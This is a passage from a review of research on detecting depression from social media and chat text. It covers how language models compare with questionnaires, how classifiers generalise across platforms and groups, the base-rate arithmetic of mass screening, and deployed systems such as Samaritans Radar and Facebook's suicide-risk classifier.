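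That result is weak evidence about how well newer methods work on social media, because none of the five newer models analysed social media posts. Four analysed transcripts of speech from people whom clinicians had assessed, and the fifth analysed diary entries. People are likely to describe symptoms in an interview about their health, and the questions can also reveal whether they are depressed. Tieleman and colleagues cite work by Burdisso and colleagues (2024) showing that many models trained on a popular set of interviews got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted prompts instead of from what the participants said, which can happen even when the labels are validated.

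The largest recent test of a language model against questionnaire scores used private conversations. Tieleman and colleagues, who all work for Slingshot AI, adapted Qwen 3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to estimate a user's PHQ-9 total from their first week of conversations with Ash. They had real scores for 3,953 users. Because few of these users had low scores, the team added estimated scores for other users to the training data, including some scores produced by a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. They tested the adapted model against the real scores of 422 users who were not in the training data.

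For the model trained on Ash conversations, the correlation was 0.67 and the AUC for a score of 10 or more was 0.88. That is well above the Facebook and Instagram results, but *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data* (Reece et al., 2017) had already reported an AUC of about 0.87 using public posts by Twitter users who completed the CES-D. At the cut-off of 10, the Ash model had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 64%. But most people who open a mental health app are already struggling, and about 80% of the test group scored 10 or more. Flagging everyone would have given an F1 of 0.89, compared with the model's 0.92. The model was also poor at identifying people who were well. Of 29 users with minimal symptoms, it placed only one in the right category and rated 10 as moderate or worse.

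Language models also do well when people write about their depression on request. In *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (2024), GPT-4 rated essays in which people described their depression, and its ratings correlated at 0.70 with the writers' own PHQ-9 scores. GPT-4 and human experts agreed more with each other (0.81) than either did with the writers. This suggests that agreement with the writers was limited partly because the essays left out some of what they reported on the questionnaire. GPT-5, a newer model, agreed with the writers less than GPT-4 did.

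Other recent work uses private text too. *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, 2026) reports that language models can predict depressed moods in teenagers within days from what they type on their phones. People type things into a phone that they would never post, so the result doesn't show what models could predict from their public posts.

There is much less evidence on public posts. Manduru and Domeniconi built a system that extracts symptom passages from Reddit histories and compared its answers with BDI-II questionnaires the users had completed. Using Gemma 3, another open model with 27 billion parameters, the system matched users' exact answers more often than earlier methods did on all three datasets, from 2019 to 2021. The main test counted only questions for which the system had found a relevant passage, so it measured how well a model can judge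 severity once someone has mentioned a symptom. It didn't measure how often depressed people mention their symptoms publicly.

In *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, Rutter (2026) found little connection between depression and negative language in newer posts. Rutter recruited 688 Reddit users and 210 users of Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter, all aged 50 or over. Participants reported whether they had ever had a depression diagnosis and completed the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts. On Bluesky, people with a past diagnosis wrote slightly more negative posts, with a correlation of −0.16. On Reddit, the link between negative posts and current symptoms was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Rutter used a word list that adjusts for negation and emphasis, so a large language model might have done better.

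Many tests of language models still use labels based on the posts themselves. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, describes a system for "scalable psychological triage" and tests Gemma 3 on a benchmark of emotions in posts. Gemma 3 had an F1 of 0.75 without special training, close to the 0.80 of a model trained for the task. That is a good result for recognising emotions, but it doesn't show whether the people the system flags are depressed.

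The strong results with newer language models come from people who were talking about how they felt, often because someone had asked them to. It remains unclear how much a current model could learn from ordinary public posts. The obvious test would be to give one the tweets that Kelley and colleagues collected and see how far it improves on 2.5%. Outside researchers would instead have to recruit new users and ask them to fill in the same questionnaires, because the team doesn't share the original tweets in case someone uses them to identify the participants.

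## Tests on other platforms, periods and populations

Researchers usually test a classifier on users held back from the dataset it was trained on. Those users posted on the same platform in the same years and were selected in the same way, so any shortcut the classifier learned in training also works in the test. It may perform much worse on other people.

One reason is that language differs between platforms. Tang and colleagues point out that Reddit users write long accounts in threads, while tweets are short and full of hashtags, so lengthy rumination could be a useful sign on Reddit but hardly appear on Twitter. Another reason is that topics can influence a classifier. One model was trained on posts by members of r/depression and users of r/AskReddit. When its developers looked for the posts that most influenced its classification of one depressed user, they found one about fears of life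 after college. That topic may help to separate the two forums, but plenty of people who aren't depressed have the same fears. Finally, the new dataset may define "depressed" differently, so a classifier's score can drop even if its outputs are as sensible as before.

### From one dataset to another

Tang and colleagues found that only five of 67 studies trained a model on one platform and tested it on another. The average performance loss they report isn't usable because, of the three papers they cite for it, one is the genomics paper mentioned earlier and another dates from 2018, four years before the period their review covers.

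Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) tested depression classifiers across several social media platforms in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* They found that classifiers performed substantially worse when trained on one platform and applied to another, and that confounding factors could lead researchers to overestimate how well a classifier works.

Losses can be large even within one platform. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) reports results for the transformer BERT on three Reddit datasets: RSDD, an eRisk dataset from 2018, and the r/depression dataset, here called "Forum". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* that the three differ in the subreddits they include, the period they cover and how their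 creators identified depressed users.

| Training data | Test on RSDD | Test on eRisk | Test on Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSDD | AUC 0.86, F1 0.53 | AUC 0.84, F1 0.44 | AUC 0.82, F1 0.47 |
| eRisk | AUC 0.81, F1 0.36 | AUC 0.95, F1 0.71 | AUC 0.83, F1 0.50 |
| Forum | AUC 0.66, F1 0.22 | AUC 0.84, F1 0.15 | AUC 0.98, F1 0.82 |

The model with the best score on its own test, an AUC of 0.98, had the worst score on another dataset, 0.66. The score of the model trained on RSDD fell the least, probably because RSDD matches users by interests and excludes posts about mental health, which leaves fewer shortcuts to learn.

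The Forum model ranked eRisk users fairly well, with an AUC of 0.84, but its threshold for flagging them was too high. Its F1 was 0.15, while flagging everyone would have given 0.22, since about one in eight users was depressed. A model that ranks users well can only score that low by flagging very few of them, so it probably missed at least four in five of the depressed users. A new threshold could fix much of this, but not the loss on RSDD, where the model ranked users poorly.

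The drop was even larger in the newest test. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained four transformers to sort posts into depression, anxiety, stress or none of these, using 35,556 posts from a collection on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. They then tested the models on 6,257 Reddit comments and 2,883 tweets. One model's earlier training had included the Reddit data. For the other three, the average AUC across the four categories was about 0.98 on the Kaggle posts, 0.64 to 0.69 on Reddit and 0.60 to 0.61 on Twitter.

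On Reddit, the main problem was missed cases of depression. For two of the models, sensitivity was 83 percentage points lower than on the Kaggle posts, so it was at most 17%.

However, the datasets also differed in their labels and text length. The Reddit comments and tweets came with emotion labels, and Pall and Yadav counted sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment on Reddit as "depression". A comment expressing disappointment with a film would therefore count as a depression case, and a model that sensibly ignored it would be marked wrong. Pall and Yadav found similar drops in performance with other groupings of the labels, but each grouping still treated ordinary sadness as a sign of a mental health condition. The texts averaged 118 words on Kaggle, 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter. The Kaggle collection also came from several platforms, which is another reason to doubt that the platform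 explains most of the drop.

### Words that change meaning

A model can also fail on the platform it was built for, because people start using words differently. *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (2022), also by Harrigian and Dredze, covers the COVID-19 pandemic, when the use of words such as "panic", "isolated" and "vulnerable" shifted. Someone who tweeted about "panic" in 2019 might have meant an anxiety attack, but in March 2020 they might have meant empty supermarket shelves.

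Suppose one such word, "panic", adds 2 to the total z in a logistic regression like the one described earlier. Adding it to a post with a z of −1 would raise the post's probability from 27% to 73%. If many people began tweeting about panic buying, the program would flag far more posts even if nobody's mood had changed.

Harrigian and Dredze found that the estimated trend in depression could change direction depending on whether the model used words with unstable meanings. This is a serious problem for monitoring a population, because the error occurred at the same time as the event whose effect people wanted to measure. Mistaking a phrase like "panic buying" for a sign of depression produces false positives, while a shift in meaning in the other direction would hide real cases.

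As a remedy, they tested restricting the model to words whose meaning has stayed stable. This can discard useful evidence, since someone who wrote about being "isolated" during a lockdown may well have been lonely too.

Their other study, on users who had disclosed a diagnosis years before, found that AUC fell only slightly over time. The two results are compatible because a model can keep ranking users about equally well while the number it flags changes.

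### Race and gender

Rai and colleagues (2024) compared word markers of depression in Black and White Facebook users. Frequent use of "I" was associated with depression in White users but not in Black users, a result also described in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*. Models trained to predict depression severity from the posts performed poorly for Black users. A model that relies on "I"-words in a group where they aren't associated with depression will miss depressed people who seldom write "I" and flag people without depression who often do.

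Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, measured how well classifiers performed for different groups of Twitter users. They used 950 users from the 2015 workshop dataset and a second dataset of 2,800 users, which includes part of the first. Half the users in each had disclosed a depression diagnosis. Because there were few Black, Asian and Hispanic users, the team combined them into one group, people of colour. The 2015 training data contained no Hispanic men.

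In the 2015 dataset, women of colour had an F1 of 0.41, compared with 0.77 for White women and 0.76 for men of colour. In the larger dataset, men of colour had the lowest score. The team then changed the mix of users in the larger dataset to see whether this would help:

| Group | F1, original data | F1, matched to US depression rates | F1, equal numbers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
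| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Matching the data to US depression rates raised scores somewhat for men of colour but lowered them for all the other groups. When each group had the same number of users, the gap narrowed almost entirely because the other groups did worse. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding users from the larger groups, which leaves less data to train the model. But a shortage of data can't fully explain the gaps, because in the 2015 dataset error rates remained higher for people of colour even when the groups were equal in size.

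Women of colour had the worst score in one dataset and the best in the other, so these results don't establish which group a new classifier would do badly on. But they show that a good overall score can hide a very poor one for some users. We can't tell from F1 alone whether those users were missed or wrongly flagged.

The race labels are also uncertain. Nobody had asked the users their race, so the team inferred it from the words in their tweets, using a program that was 82% accurate in its own tests. The team kept only users whose label had a confidence score of at least 95%, a cutoff that probably excluded people whose writing isn't typical of their group. Among the remaining users, the usual link between depression and first-person pronouns was missing for people of colour in the 2015 dataset and for men of colour in the larger one, which agrees with the Facebook result.

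### Country and language

Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, tested whether classifiers trained on standard Twitter datasets work for English-language users in seven countries. They searched tweets from 2015 to 2022 for phrases such as "I'm depressed" and used location tags to identify each user's country. They read the posts of 1,556 candidates and judged that 267 had genuinely disclosed depression. They added 264 comparison users from the same countries who had not used the search phrases.

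Their most sensitive classifier was MentalLongformer, a transformer that accepts long texts. They trained it on the 2017 Twitter dataset, and it had a sensitivity of 93% and an F1 of 0.92 on that dataset's test set. The table shows its results by country, with precision calculated from the published sensitivity and F1.

| Country | Depressed users | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 45 | 95% | 58% |
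| Australia | 31 | 93% | 55% |
| United States | 64 | 84% | 52% |
| South Africa | 35 | 71% | 63% |
| India | 19 | 68% | 72% |
| Nigeria | 15 | 33% | 71% |
| Philippines | 58 | 31% | 70% |

Sensitivity was 90% for the three richer countries together and 48% for the other four. A logistic regression trained on the same data had a wider gap, 76% against 17%. Ali and colleagues conclude that the models work worse in the Global South, and this is clearly true of the share of cases missed.

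The classifier looks less accurate in the richer countries once precision is considered. About half the users in the test were depressed, so flagging everyone would have given a precision of about 50%, barely below the classifier's 52% in the United States. If the comparison users were spread across countries in the same way as the depressed users, the classifier wrongly flagged about three-quarters of comparison users in the three richer countries and about a quarter in the other four. It would therefore miss most depressed people in the Philippines and wrongly flag many healthy people in the United States.

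Some of the missed users mixed English with another language in a single post, which an English-language model may handle badly. Word use also differed between countries, with "god" and "life" among the most common words in Nigeria and India, and "work" and "day" in the richer countries. The true gap could be wider, since the study included only people who tweeted mainly in English and announced their depression in phrases the team had searched for.

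A model built for another language may need different signs. In *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* (2023), first-person singular pronouns did little to help predict depression on Weibo. The researchers suggest that depressed users often leave out the subject of a sentence, and that Chinese writers also use "I" to create closeness with the reader. The study's best correlation was 0.33, the lowest in the review by Tang and colleagues.

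None of these comparisons between groups used a model comparable to the leading chatbots of 2026. Newer models were trained on far more text in far more languages, so they may well be better at interpreting a post that switches between English and Tagalog. But a better grasp of language wouldn't help them detect depression in people who express it in ways the labels don't capture.

### How common the weaknesses are

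Two reviews used PROBAST, a checklist for judging whether a prediction study is likely to give misleading results. The smaller one, by Cao and colleagues, covered 47 studies. Nearly two-thirds relied mainly on Twitter, more than 90% used English-language posts, and 80% used non-random samples. According to HackerNoon's *Can AI Tell When You're Depressed*, which reprints the review's summary, only 27.7% tuned their models properly, choosing the settings systematically. About 17% did not adequately separate training data from test data, which can invalidate a score.

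Only 23% of the studies explicitly dealt with negation, although transformers may not need a separate step for it. A more serious problem is that about a quarter did not use suitable measures for uneven data, where accuracy alone can mislead.

Sinag and Babaran-Sinag, in *Bias-Aware Systematic Review of AI-Based Mental Health Detection Using Social Media*, screened 3,861 records and included 308 studies from 2015 to 2025. They found that the studies relied heavily on Twitter and Reddit. Among the major gaps they list is a lack of external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from another source. They also found that many studies did not explain how they had handled uneven data or report which platform the posts came from. The move to transformers has not fixed these problems, because researchers can build a better model without testing it on data from elsewhere.

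### What reduces the losses

The simplest precaution is to put all of a person's posts in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a classifier can recognise someone's writing habits and repeat the label it learned for that person. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (Utsa, 2026) cites an estimate that having the same authors in both sets inflates scores by 5 to 10 percentage points, but that figure comes from programs that identify authors, and the effect on depression detection may be larger or smaller.

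Utsa split 286,994 Reddit posts, half of them from anxiety forums, into training and test sets by author and still got an F1 of 0.89. But the comparison posts had no consistent user IDs, so it is hard to be sure that their authors were kept apart. Splitting by author also doesn't remove differences between forums, which remain the same in both sets.

Another approach is to limit what a model can learn. The researchers who tested BERT on the three Reddit datasets also built a two-stage detector. First, nine small classifiers scored each post for the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. The team trained them on posts containing phrases such as "can't sleep", after filtering out many negations and posts about other people. A second model then judged the user from those nine scores alone, so it had no direct access to clues like the topic of a post.

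With the Forum dataset for training, this raised the AUC on RSDD from BERT's 0.66 to 0.78 and the F1 from 0.22 to 0.35, but it lowered the AUC on the Forum dataset's own test from 0.98 to 0.92. When the team added a tenth score that the model could use for anything that improved its predictions, the AUC on RSDD dropped to 0.59, evidently because the model used the extra score for shortcuts. A program that only counted phrases from the symptom lists also had an F1 of 0.35 on RSDD, so much of BERT's apparent skill was of no use on that dataset. All three datasets used proxy labels, so a detector that works on all of them might still do badly against a questionnaire.

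In *Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data*, researchers trained classifiers only on posts from before each user's diagnosis, when people are less likely to discuss treatment or the diagnosis itself. This improved results on users whose labels came from a survey.

Developers can also retrain a model on labelled posts from the platform where they intend to use it. Pall and Yadav did this with 625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets, and the AUC rose by an average of 0.22. BERT's AUC on Reddit, for example, rose from 0.64 to 0.82. But the retraining also taught the models the new emotion labels, so the gain doesn't show how much they learned about the platform. Pall and Yadav also ran each retraining only once.

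The same small samples can correct overconfidence. On Twitter, the models' confidence differed from their accuracy by about 50 percentage points. Temperature scaling reduces this gap by dividing a model's raw scores by a constant, chosen to fit the sample. In a yes-or-no model, a raw score of 4 means a probability of 98%, but dividing it by 8 gives 0.5, or 62%. Across both platforms, temperature scaling cut the average gap from 36 points to 4. This makes the probabilities more accurate, but the models are no better at telling who is depressed. Their AUC hardly changed, because dividing every score by the same number barely affects the order.

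Reporting results by group can show which people a model is likely to miss or wrongly flag, though it doesn't improve the model. It requires many more people than most studies have. The 33% sensitivity in Nigeria means the classifier found 5 of 15 depressed users, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 58%. Narrowing the interval to roughly ten points either side would require close to 100 depressed users from Nigeria alone.

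## What the error rates mean when many people are scanned

Most of the test sets described so far had a far higher proportion of depressed people than the general population does, and often about half of the users were labeled as depressed. A platform that scanned all its users would be scanning a group with a smaller share of depressed people, so most of the detector's flags could be wrong even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

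### A worked example with 100,000 users

Suppose 8% of 100,000 users are depressed. That is a reasonable figure for US adults. *US illicit drug use rose by 7.8 million people since 2021*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports official survey results showing that 7.4% had a major depressive episode in 2025, down from 8.5% in 2021. The share depressed on any given day is lower, because the survey counts anyone who had an episode during the year.

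Now apply the questionnaire-based classifier from *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, with its sensitivity of 52% and specificity of 63%. It flags 4,160 of the 8,000 depressed users and misses 3,840. It also flags 37% of the other 92,000, which adds 34,040 false flags. Only 4,160 of its 38,200 flags, or about 11%, are correct. The general formula is:

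precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A user picked at random has an 8% chance of being depressed, so a flag from this classifier is very weak evidence that any particular user is depressed. About 6% of the users it doesn't flag are depressed.

The table also includes the same team's keyword-based classifier and the PHQ-9 at its usual cut-off of 10. For the PHQ-9, it uses the pooled sensitivity and specificity given earlier, both 85%.

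| Method | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Precision at 8% | Precision if half are depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, questionnaire label | 4,160 | 34,040 | 3,840 | 11% | 58% |
| Classifier, keyword label | 6,152 | 10,212 | 1,848 | 38% | 87% |
| PHQ-9, cut-off of 10 | 6,800 | 13,800 | 1,200 | 33% | 85% |

The last column shows how an evenly split test set understates the problem. Such a set has one non-depressed user for every depressed one, while this population has 11.5. Each non-depressed user has a 37% chance of a false flag in either group, so the number of false flags per correct one rises from 0.7 in the test set to 8.2 in this population.

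The keyword-based classifier looks more precise than the PHQ-9 only because its figures measure how well it predicted keyword use, not depression. The figures in the first row also need some caution, because about 45% of Kelley and colleagues' participants scored above the questionnaire's cut-off. The classifier was therefore predicting something much more common than major depression, and its error rates for the disorder itself could be better or worse.

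Precision also depends on whom the detector scans and what counts as depression. SAMHSA found that 15.1% of US adolescents had a major depressive episode in 2025. If the first classifier worked as well on them as on adults, 20% of its flags would be correct. *National, State-Level, and County-Level Prevalence Estimates of Adults Aged ≥18 Years* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of 18.5%, because it counts adults who had ever received a diagnosis. At that prevalence, with the same error rates, precision would be 24%, although many of the "correct" flags would go to people who had recovered.

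### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more depressed people, and how favourable this trade-off is depends on the detector. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) lists average accuracy figures for the PHQ-9 at cut-offs from 5 to 15. At 15, its sensitivity is 52%, the same as the Twitter classifier's, but its specificity is 94%. It would find as many depressed users as the classifier, 4,160, with 5,520 false flags instead of 34,040. At a cut-off of 5, it would find 7,520 depressed users but wrongly flag 42,320 other people.

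Flagging fewer people helps little when the classifier is weak. Another of Kelley and colleagues' classifiers had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 79%. It would reduce the number of flags from 38,200 to 21,960, but only 12% of those flags would be correct.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a depressed person is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and a correct flag carries no penalty, it makes sense to flag anyone whose chance of being depressed is above 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 9%. eRisk's penalties of 1 for a miss and 0.1296 for a false alarm put the threshold at 11.5%. The people the Twitter classifier flags have, on average, a slightly lower chance of being depressed than this. Even if all its correct flags came early enough to avoid a penalty, its total penalty for the 100,000 users would be 8,252, compared with 8,000 for flagging nobody.

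This reasoning only works if the probabilities reflect how common depression is in the population being scanned. A classifier trained on data split evenly between depressed and non-depressed users behaves as if half of all users were depressed. When it gives someone a probability of 80%, the odds are 4 to 1. In a population where 8% are depressed, the odds should be 4 × 8 ÷ 92, or about 0.35 to 1, which is a probability of 26%.

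Researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing whichever threshold scores best on their own data. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* covers 100 studies, half of which had no more than 28 participants with major depression. The best-scoring threshold ranged from 3 to 18 across the studies. Some of that spread may come from real differences between the groups tested, but with so few participants with depression, the threshold that scores best depends largely on chance.

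Whoever sets the threshold is rarely affected by both kinds of error. A clinic that phones everyone flagged spends staff time on false flags. If each call took 20 minutes, finding one depressed person with the Twitter classifier would take about three hours. Kelley and colleagues warn that false positives could overwhelm a doctor even if the patients had agreed to monitoring. A company using flags to advertise antidepressants would lose very little on each wrong one, so it might prefer a low threshold and leave the consequences to the people it wrongly flagged. A missed case harms the depressed person, and the operator may never hear about it because nobody follows up with unflagged users.

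### Scanning the same people repeatedly

Scanning the same person repeatedly makes a false flag more likely. Suppose a much better detector, with a specificity of 99%, scans everyone once a week. If its errors were independent from week to week, someone who stayed well would have a 0.99⁵², or 59%, chance of getting through the year without a flag. About 37,400 of the 92,000 users without depression, or 41%, would be flagged at least once.

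In practice, errors aren't independent. A user who often quotes sad lyrics might set off the detector every week, while many others never would, so the true share would be between 1% and 41%. Repeated scans also give the detector more chances to find people who are depressed. Requiring several positive results in a row, as Chiu's detector did, removes one-off mistakes, but it doesn't help the user who quotes lyrics, and it delays correct alarms.

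### Correcting an estimate for a whole population

Researchers who want to estimate how common depression is can allow for false flags if they know how many to expect. The share of people flagged is:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Köse and colleagues build their model on this equation. Solving it for prevalence gives a correction:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

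The Twitter classifier flagged 38.2% of the 100,000 users. Correcting for its sensitivity (0.52) and specificity (0.63) gives an estimated depression rate of (0.382 + 0.63 − 1) ÷ (0.52 + 0.63 − 1) = 0.012 ÷ 0.15 = 8%, which matches the true rate.

But the estimate is right only because the calculation used the exact specificity. If researchers believed the specificity was 65% when it was 63%, they would get 0.032 ÷ 0.17, or 19%. If they believed it was 61%, they would get −6%, which is impossible. Dividing by a number as small as 0.15 magnifies errors. For the PHQ-9, the divisor is 0.70, and overestimating the specificity by two points would raise the estimate only from 8% to 11%. The classifier's specificity was measured on a few hundred people, so it could easily be six points off.

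Tracking the trend over time avoids part of this problem, but the share of users flagged changes much less than the rate of depression. If depression rose from 8% to 10%, the share flagged would rise by 2 × 0.15, or 0.3 percentage points. If a few words changed meaning, as happened during the pandemic, that could hide a rise that small or create a false one.

Even PHQ-9 results are hard to correct for error. Köse and colleagues had complete scores for 8,301 adults in a US health survey, and 788 of them (9.5%) scored 10 or more. At the 85% specificity measured in other studies, 15% of people would score that high even if nobody were depressed. Because 15% is more than 9.5%, the correction formula gives a negative prevalence. The specificity was probably higher in this survey.

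Köse and colleagues used a Bayesian model, which treats sensitivity and specificity as uncertain instead of fixed. Its estimates of prevalence ranged from 16.0% with a cut-off of 5 to 3.9% with a cut-off of 13. The 95% credible interval for the 16.0% estimate ran from 0.3% to 87.8%, which excludes very few possible values. They also describe a European study that used this approach. The share of high scores differed widely between countries, but the study could not establish that depression was more common in one country than another.

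### Comparing social media estimates with surveys

Most teams avoid the correction by calculating an index and checking whether it rises and falls with survey results. In *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations*, De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz (2013) trained a classifier on posts by 117 people with high CES-D scores and 157 with very low ones. They counted every post by the first group as "depression-indicative", including one by someone who was happy to have a job again. Their index was how far the number of such posts exceeded its usual level, minus the same figure for all other posts.

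De Choudhury and colleagues applied their depression index to about 132 million tweets from 2010 and compared the results for US states with those of a 2008 telephone survey. The correlation was 0.51, so the index accounted for about a quarter of the variation between states. It also seemed to overestimate depression, particularly among women. The researchers suggest that it may have counted ordinary negativity as depression.

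A much larger study, *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* (Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024), used nearly a billion tweets by 2.2 million people from 2019 and 2020. The researchers scored each user's words with a weighted list from Facebook, after removing words that people used differently on Twitter. They also gave more weight to groups that Twitter underrepresents. When they compared weekly national averages with a Gallup survey, the correlation was 0.67 between the anxiety scores and worry, but only 0.34 between the depression scores and sadness. The survey covered just 22 weeks, so both figures are rough, and sadness isn't the same as depression.

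With at least 50 users per county, yearly depression scores from Twitter had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.33 for Gallup's sadness question. This consistency makes the scores useful for comparing small areas if they measure depression, but a biased word list can produce the same error every time. Mangalik and colleagues say it is unclear whether a rise in depressive language means a rise in diagnoses.

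Results can also differ by symptom. *Indications of Depressive Symptoms During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Germany* (Cohrdes, Yenikent and colleagues, 2021) compared 88,900 tweets with a national survey of 9,011 people from the first half of 2020. Changes over time in tiredness, sleep problems and feelings of worthlessness matched closely, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.93. However, the two core symptoms of depression, low mood and loss of interest, kept rising on Twitter after Germany relaxed its ban on social contact, but not in the survey.

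The two groups differed greatly in age, which may explain some of this. Software that guessed users' ages attributed 58% of the tweets to people aged 18 to 24, while more than half of the survey sample was 50 or older.

### The dispute over screening everyone

Official bodies disagree about whether doctors should screen every adult for depression with a questionnaire. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel on preventive care, recommends it. Its *Final Recommendation Statement* adds that people who screen positive need further evaluation and, if appropriate, treatment. Medical Xpress (2022), summarising the evidence behind the draft recommendation, reports that depression was less common 6 to 12 months after screening programmes, with an odds ratio of 0.60. If 20% of people would otherwise have been depressed, about 13% would be depressed after screening.

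The UK National Screening Committee decided against screening adults for depression in 2020, for reasons given in *UK NSC consults on screening for depression in adults* (2026). The test would wrongly identify many people, and it was uncertain whether screening would reduce the harm depression does. The committee also didn't know whether treating milder depression prevents severe depression later, or how well the UK was already identifying and managing depression.

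The evidence review behind the consultation, the UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for depression in adults* (2026), puts the precision of screening questionnaires at 10–32% in the general population. It also identifies overdiagnosis as a risk. Around 11% of people have symptoms too mild for a diagnosis, and in some studies only 10–12% of these people developed a more severe disorder. Treating all of them would mean treating many who would never have become seriously ill.

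Both bodies accept that treatment for depression works, but they differ over what the evidence on screening has to show. The US panel gave weight to results within a year, while the UK review looked for benefits of treating milder depression that lasted beyond two years. The UK review also looked for direct comparisons of screened and unscreened people, and excluded a systematic review partly because only one of its studies had made that comparison. The US case depends on good follow-up, which a platform scanning posts may be unable to provide. The UK's concern about false positives applies even more strongly to the Twitter classifier.

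The UK review found only three new studies that met its criteria. The largest, in Taiwan, compared nearly five million adults who had been screened with an equal number who had not. The screened group was 63% more likely to start treatment for depression and 7% less likely to enter a psychiatric hospital, but suicide did not differ overall between the groups. In a US trial, 1,500 heart patients received no screening, screening with a note to their doctor, or screening with a note and an offer of treatment. After 18 months, the three groups had about the same quality of life and number of days without depression. The review recommended that the committee shelve the topic until important new evidence appears, and the committee consulted on that proposal until August 2026.

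## Deployed systems: what happens when someone acts on a flag

Most deployed systems look for suicide risk or acute distress rather than depression. These overlap, since thoughts of death or suicide are one of the nine symptoms of depression, but most people with depression are not in immediate danger. Immediate danger can justify a call to the police, but a symptom such as weeks of poor sleep can't.

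Much of what operators have learned about suicide flags still applies to depression. Both kinds of detector misread jokes and song lyrics, and both search for something rare, so many of their flags are wrong. In both cases, operators have to decide whom to tell. Some vendors don't separate the two. Navigate360, which sells monitoring to schools, advertises scanning that can catch signs of depression as well as suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

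### Samaritans Radar

The British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free Twitter plug-in, on 29 October 2014. Anyone could sign up to have it scan the tweets of the people they followed. It looked for phrases like "help me" and "hate myself", according to The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll*, and for mentions of being depressed or needing someone to talk to. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and asked whether they were worried, without notifying the person who had written it. Subscribers who said yes got advice on offering support.

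Cardiff University's *Collaborative Online Social Media Observatory contributes to potentially life-saving mobile app* (2014) describes how a team at the university used text mining and machine learning to compile a vocabulary of suicidal thoughts on Twitter, which informed Radar's algorithm. Samaritans wanted to give people a second chance to see a worrying tweet they had missed. The charity also pointed to a 2013 study that found an association between rates of at-risk tweets and suicide rates, though this is weak evidence that any particular tweet comes from someone in danger.

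Objections came within days, many from people with mental health problems who used Twitter for support. According to the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, the app was already analysing more than 900,000 accounts on 30 October, without their owners' knowledge or consent. Anyone can follow a public account, so a bully or stalker could sign up and get an email when their target seemed most vulnerable. Critics also feared that people would censor their tweets and lose the support they had found by being open. People could opt out by sending Samaritans a message, but they had to know about Radar first.

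The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote to the charity that December. A post on a data protection blog, Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), reproduces the letter. Samaritans had argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. The ICO replied that people would take an email from a respected charity more seriously than the original tweet, and that some of those flagged might not be in distress. It cited media reports that only 4% of alerts were genuine. It concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with data protection law, though it knew of no complaint indicating that anyone had suffered harm.

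The letter also mentions that the charity had tested the app on many people, but that most had some connection to the project. They were probably the least likely to object to it.

Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later, and closed it permanently in March 2015, deleting all its data. Radar had run for only nine days, too short to learn whether its alerts had led anyone to help a friend.

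### Facebook and Instagram

Facebook sends its flags to its own staff first. Users could already report worrying posts to trained reviewers, and in 2017 the company added a classifier to find posts that nobody had reported. Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, explains that early versions flagged too many posts like "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". The engineers improved the classifier by adding negative examples that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless. These were much more useful than random posts because they contained the same alarming words as posts that showed real risk.

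The system scored both the post and the comments under it. Comments like "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under the most serious posts, while "I'm here for you" suggested less urgency. A random forest combined these scores with the time of day and day of the week. The comments probably help the system recognize jokes, since friends usually know when someone is joking, but it has less information when nobody replies.

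A reviewer then reads the flagged post and can show its author helpline numbers or suggest contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, Facebook may ask local emergency services to make a "wellness check", usually a visit.

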